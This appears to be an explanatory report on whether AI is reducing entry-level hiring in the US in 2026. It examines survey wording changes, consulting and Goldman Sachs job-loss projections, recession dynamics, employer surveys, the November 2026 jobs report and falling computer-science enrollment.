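His wording matches a question the Census Bureau used to ask in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Lichtenberg reported that the bureau broadened the question in November 2025 to cover AI use "in any business function". A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write its advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Under the new wording, 19.5% of American workplaces were using AI in late May 2026, about the time Daco spoke, and 25.0% were by December. His figure was about half the share measured with the new question at the time, although it was a reasonable answer to the older, narrower question.

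The jump from 10% to 19.5% is partly due to the change in wording, so AI use did not necessarily double. The rise from 19.5% to 25.0% is a real increase, because the question stayed the same. In May, 22.7% of workplaces expected to be using AI within six months, so adoption has been faster than employers predicted.

The share of firms that use AI can also be very different from the share of workers they employ. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 5 workers each and 10 firms with 500 each. If 10 of the small firms and 5 of the large ones use AI, they make up 15% of firms but employ 47% of workers (2,550 of 5,450). Large American workplaces are more likely to adopt AI than small ones. More than half of those with over 250 employees expect to be using it within six months, while growth in its use has slowed among those with fewer than 10.

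Employees can also use AI when their firm has no plans for it. In surveys cited by the Stanford team, close to 50% of American workers use it. But people who work for a firm that uses AI may not use it themselves, so a measure of use by firms can't replace a measure of use by workers, or vice versa.

This difference matters for how much AI could explain. If hiring fell only at firms that use AI, then:

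overall gap = share of young exposed workers at those firms × relative fall in their numbers there

Daco's figure is a share of firms. If it were a share of workers, it would nearly settle the question, because firms that employed only 10% of these workers couldn't produce a 19% gap even by getting rid of all of them. If the firms employed half of these workers, cutting that number by 38% would be enough.

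By the same calculation, the firms that visibly adopted AI early could have contributed only a little to the 19% gap. The adopters in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study had 16% of employment, and their junior employment fell by about 9% relative to other firms in the first six quarters. If they employed a similar share of all juniors, that would have reduced junior employment across the sample by about 1.4%. The study's method misses firms whose staff use AI informally, so the true effect could be larger. But for AI to explain most of the gap, its effect must have reached many more employers since then, or have been much stronger in the most exposed jobs.

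## Whether junior hiring will recover

Matos expected hiring to rebound once companies finish their big AI investments. But if AI is taking over junior work, many of the lost jobs won't come back. The two views differ on how long the spending will last and what work will be left for beginners when it ends.

### Whether the money moves back

When Matos told CBS News that he hoped the money would move back into wages, he was treating AI as expensive to set up but much cheaper to run. Some AI spending is a one-time cost, such as connecting a system to a company's records. But companies also pay to use AI every month, and they pay more as they give it more work.

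Suppose a company takes $1 million a year from its wage budget to install AI, and the system then costs $600,000 a year to run. Only $400,000 a year is freed up, and the company can spend it on shareholders or more AI instead of staff. Matos also said the new roles will be different from the old ones, so even if the money goes back into wages, it may pay for experienced people rather than juniors.

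If AI is replacing juniors, the end of the investment boom will make little difference to junior hiring. Cheaper AI would then give employers even less reason to hire beginners, whereas in Matos's view it should leave more money for wages.

The pessimistic view assumes that little new work for beginners will appear. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that AI will eliminate vast amounts of office work. He sees people spending less time on the core task and more on checking and supervising, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). His view is reassuring about the total number of jobs, but less so about jobs for beginners, who are usually worse at spotting mistakes.

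### The projection that 15% of jobs could go

In May, CBS News reported a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) projection that up to 15% of US jobs could disappear over five years. The figure comes from Emerson, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Will Reshape More Jobs Than It Replaces*, which BCG published in April. They projected that AI could eliminate 10% to 15% of jobs in five years "or perhaps further in the future". The May article omitted the lower end of the range and the possible delay. Another CBS News article, *AI will affect more than half of all U.S. jobs, analysis finds*, gave the full range.

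Emerson and colleagues started with about 1,500 roles covering 165 million jobs. They divided each role into tasks and judged which ones current AI could do. A task counted if it followed established rules, used data an AI system could get, and needed no physical presence and little personal judgment or open-ended reasoning. A role's automation potential is the share of working time spent on such tasks.

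The average potential was 40%. The researchers judged that companies were unlikely to make major changes to roles below that level in the next four to five years. They sorted the remaining 43% of jobs by whether AI would replace people or assist them, and by whether lower costs would bring in much more business. The table shows all six groups.

| Group | Share of jobs | AI's main effect | Demand for the output | Example |
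|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified | 5% | Assists people | Can grow | Software engineers |
| Rebalanced | 14% | Assists people | Limited | Content marketers |
| Divergent | 12% | Replaces people | Can grow | Insurance sales agents |
| Substituted | 12% | Replaces people | Limited | Call-center representatives |
| Enabled | 23% | Speeds up some tasks | Not assessed | Lab technicians |
| Limited exposure | 34% | Changes little | Not assessed | Teachers |

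Only the divergent and substituted groups enter the projection:

jobs at risk = substituted jobs × automation potential + divergent jobs × automation potential × demand adjustment

The demand adjustment runs from 0.5 to 1. At 0.5, extra business saves half of the divergent jobs that automation would otherwise eliminate, and at 1 it saves none. If automation potential in both groups averaged 60%, for example, the formula would put 10.8% of all jobs at risk at 0.5 and 14.4% at 1. The 15% figure is close to the second result, which assumes that lower costs bring in no extra work.

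The projected loss is 16.5 to 25 million jobs. This is a gross figure, because Emerson and colleagues also expect AI to create many jobs but don't subtract them. They say it is not a forecast of unemployment. They also assume AI gets no better than it was in early 2026, so the estimate is too low if newer systems can do more. For instance, they put software engineers in the amplified group because AI couldn't yet take over work such as system design, but said this might change.

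The calculation treats everyone in a role alike, so it can't show how many of the losses would be junior jobs. In the text, Emerson and colleagues say that juniors in the divergent group are more at risk in the short term, while senior work may grow. They think some companies are freezing hiring before AI has had any real effect, and call this a temporary phase. But they expect AI to take over much of the routine work that used to justify hiring large groups of beginners. They think new kinds of entry-level job will eventually replace the old ones, with beginners supervising AI and handling exceptions.

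This forecast is more plausible than one of a full rebound or a permanent freeze, but it is a consulting firm's judgment and not a result of its model. BCG also advises companies on reorganizing their workforces, so it benefits if executives believe they need to reorganize.

### Layoffs in the next recession

In October 2026, Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimated that up to 9% of American workers could be displaced during the transition to AI, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%, as Lichtenberg reported. Both figures assume that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%.

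Briggs had made the same assumption in August 2025, when he and Sarah Dong put displacement at 6% to 7%, so the higher figure doesn't mean that he now expects more from AI. According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026), he switched from estimating how many people would be unemployed to estimating how many would leave existing jobs. The new method assumes that every 1% of productivity growth from technology adds 0.5% to 0.6% to the rate of job destruction over the next two years, so a 15% gain would add 7.5% to 9%.

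Nine percent is about 15 million people, and Briggs spreads the losses over ten years, which comes to 1.5 million a year. BCG's projection would mean 3.3 to 5 million a year if it all happened within five years. For comparison, Goldman says the US economy already creates 25 to 35 million new jobs a year.

Keum told CBS News that AI's major impact would come from reduced hiring of juniors, but Goldman's long-run forecast puts much more weight on existing workers losing their jobs. The 9% and the 3% aren't strictly comparable, since many displaced workers would find other work. Still, if Briggs is right, Keum's description of 2026 won't hold for the whole transition.

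Briggs expects the change to come with a recession. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, has been stable while the economy grew. It fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and didn't recover. Briggs also studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted. Employment in them fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point rise in the national unemployment rate.

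Attrition helps explain why. Suppose 10% of a company's staff leave every year, and AI lets it manage with 5% fewer people. It can shrink by that much by leaving half of the vacancies unfilled. If a recession also reduces its workload by 15%, it needs 19% fewer people (1 − 0.95 × 0.85), and it must lay off about 9% of its staff to adjust within the year. That share could well be higher, because people quit less often when other jobs are scarce.

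The effect on unemployment depends heavily on when the job losses come. Briggs calculated that AI would add less than one percentage point to the unemployment rate at its peak if the losses came evenly over ten years and most people who lost jobs found work within a year. The first line below roughly reproduces his result, using a labor force of 168 million. In the second, half of the losses come in a two-year recession.

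spread evenly: 15 million ÷ 10 = 1.5 million out of work at a time, or 0.9%

half in two years: 7.5 million ÷ 2 = 3.75 million out of work at a time, or 2.2%

The 2.2% would come on top of the recession's other job losses, and people would probably need more than a year to find work.

Four recessions are a small sample, and machine operators lose their jobs when demand for factory goods slumps, whether or not anyone automates their work. That routine jobs did not recover afterwards is better evidence that technology was involved. It is also evidence against a full recovery in the junior jobs that AI can do, although total employment did recover after each of those recessions.

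In its outlook for 2027, Goldman expects the economy to grow by 2.4% and employers to continue hiring and firing few workers. It expects AI to displace more workers in later years. In early November, the four-week average of new weekly unemployment claims was 195,000, the lowest in the history of the series.

### The November jobs report

It is unclear from the latest employment figures whether a downturn has begun. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000. Unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, but only because the labor force shrank by about 178,000. The labor force has shrunk by a million over the past year.

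Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, called the report "awesomely strong". He argued that employers can't add many jobs because the economy is at or near full employment, which leaves few people to hire. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal, called the same report "shockingly bad".

Weinberg's reading should help beginners, since employers who can't find experienced people have a reason to train new ones. But a shortage of workers normally raises wages, and hourly pay rose only 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%. Employers were also still hiring at a low rate in October.

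AI is not an obvious cause of November's losses. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing 13,000 and government 12,000, and language models don't do most of that work. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* that payrolls had also fallen in February and July. February's loss of 156,000 was far larger than November's, and another small loss does not amount to a recession.

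The Federal Reserve will probably raise its key interest rate on 9 December to about 4.1%, the second increase since September, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). Higher rates would give employers another reason to hire less, whatever they do with AI.

### What employers expect

Employers' expectations range from strong growth in junior hiring to sharp cuts. The most hopeful answers come from *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era*, for which Strada, an American organization that works on education and employment, surveyed nearly 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders in spring 2026. About 46% expected AI to increase their entry-level hiring that year, and 17% expected AI to reduce it. Among employers that said some factor was significantly increasing their entry-level hiring, 27% named greater use of AI as the most important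 one.

These results cover only employers that have at least explored using AI, according to Kentucky Chamber Bottom Line's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). They are hard to reconcile with Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that firms adopting AI hired fewer juniors than other firms. One possible reason is that Strada counted employers, not jobs. If nine small companies each hire one more beginner and a large one hires 50 fewer, 90% of the companies report an increase even though total hiring of beginners falls by 41. A growing company may also credit AI for hiring it would have done anyway.

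The German managers in Rost and Stephany's study were much gloomier. Before the experiment on routine and complex tasks, they said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years:

| Expected effect of AI | Entry-level hiring | Hiring of experienced people |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Among information-economy firms with at least 100 employees, 43% expected to hire fewer beginners. Large firms employ more people, so a count of firms may understate the effect on jobs. The figures leave out firms that didn't need beginners, and they don't show how many jobs each manager had in mind.

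Rost and Stephany also have some evidence on Goldman's argument about recessions. Among firms whose revenue was falling and that expected it to fall further, 41.9% thought AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with no clear trend in revenue. This is consistent with companies automating when business is bad. But growth alone may not bring the jobs back. About 40% of firms with steadily growing revenue also expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring, although more of these firms expected an increase too.

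In surveys, executives and recruiters at large companies tend to agree with the German managers. The consulting firm Oliver Wyman and the New York Stock Exchange surveyed 415 chief executives, and 43% expected to put less emphasis on entry-level hiring, up from 17% a year earlier, according to VCPost's *More Companies Looking To Slash Junior Roles* (2026). About a third planned to prioritize mid-level staff, and only 10% senior staff. The Graduate Management Admission Council surveyed more than 600 recruiters worldwide, over half of them at Fortune 500 companies. A third of employers in that survey said they were replacing entry-level jobs with AI, Fortune reported (2026).

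Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the questions. Gartner (2026), a research firm, asked 110 heads of human resources in late 2025 whether any business leader in their organization had stopped hiring for entry-level roles because of AI. Twenty-two percent said yes. A company where one department has stopped hiring beginners can still hire more of them overall, so it could say yes to Gartner and also report an increase in entry-level hiring to Strada.

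Employers announced 36% more planned hires through November 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and 41% fewer job cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. But 2025 was a weak year, and the hiring total doesn't show how many of the new posts are for beginners. Actual hiring has barely changed since the end of 2025, so the better plans have not yet led to a noticeable recovery for people starting their careers.

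### Missing a first job and losing a later one

Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei used a government survey to study more than 15,000 people who had lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. Since 2025, people who lost AI-exposed jobs have taken about a month longer to find work than others who lost jobs, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to still be unemployed a year later. The one-year result can cover only people who lost their jobs early in the period since 2025, so it probably depends on few cases.

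Workers aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer to return to full-time work than others who had lost their jobs, while those under 35 took about three weeks longer. In Mei's earlier research, the real earnings of workers who had lost jobs to technology since 1979 grew more slowly for years afterwards. Over ten years, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as the rest.

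Mei found this encouraging for recent graduates. But Lichtenberg points out that the survey covers only people who had a job to lose. A 24-year-old programmer with two years' experience may find another job fairly quickly, while a classmate who never got a first programming job doesn't appear in Mei's data.

Research on people who graduate in recessions is a better guide to what that classmate stands to lose. In *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz followed Canadian college graduates through their early careers. Those who graduated in a typical recession initially earned about 9% less than those who graduated in better times. The gap halved within five years and closed after about ten. If it shrank steadily over the first five years and again over the next five, the total loss was about 45% of one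 year's pay.

The graduates caught up largely by moving from worse employers to better ones, which is harder when employers of every kind are hiring few people, as they are now. Recessions also end, whereas AI may keep reducing the number of junior jobs in an occupation even when the economy is healthy. But unemployment is only 4.0%, so someone who can't get a job in an exposed occupation has a better chance of finding other work than a graduate in a recession would.

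For an individual, losing a job at 50 is probably worse than getting a late start at 22. Of people who lost long-held jobs between 2023 and 2025, 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64 were working again by January 2026, compared with 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54. If Briggs is right about recessions, AI could eventually harm older workers most, even though it has harmed young workers more so far.

### Students' choices and the advice to workers

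Young people are already moving away from computing. Undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, and by 18% over two years, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Total undergraduate enrollment rose by 0.6%, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). The computing figures include students in every year of their degrees, so the fall among new entrants was probably much larger, unless many existing students changed subject.

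Graduate programs in computing shrank even more, by 27% over two years, but AI is only one possible reason. Master's enrollment fell sharply across all subjects, and The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also mentions the cost of study and new limits on federal loans.

Students who avoided computing in 2026 were responding to the job market at the time, but most of those starting a degree that year will graduate around 2030. If Matos is right and hiring rebounds, employers may then have too few programmers, and the students who stayed in computing will do well. If AI keeps reducing the number of junior programming jobs, avoiding computing will have been a sensible choice, although the students who stayed will have fewer competitors.

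The experts in the CBS News article advised people already looking for work to combine AI skills with adaptability. Matos said employers want people who accept risk and keep learning, and called this "a personality trait as much as it's a skill-set". That makes the advice hard to follow. Lee suggested learning what AI can do and looking for the skills that remain human.

Strada's survey supports the second half of Lee's advice better than the first. Employers rated AI literacy the least important of eight skills in entry-level graduate hires, at 3.6 out of 5, while critical thinking and communication each scored 4.3. AI literacy may still help an applicant who is otherwise equal to the rest, and Emerson and colleagues think recent graduates could sometimes benefit from knowing AI better than their older coworkers.

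There is some indirect evidence that adaptability helps workers. Rost and Stephany cite research by Carpanelli and colleagues, who found that workers with a broad range of skills were more likely to move into occupations less exposed to automation. Specialists, however, tended to work in better-paid occupations. People with broad skills may also differ in other ways that help them change jobs. The research does not test whether a beginner who follows the experts' advice is more likely to be hired.

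Employers told Strada that they value experience most. They preferred graduates who had already worked in a similar role, followed by those with an internship in the same industry or relevant project work. Graduates with perfect grades but no work history came last. An internship or a substantial project would therefore probably help a student more than another course on AI, but companies that stop hiring beginners may offer fewer internships too.
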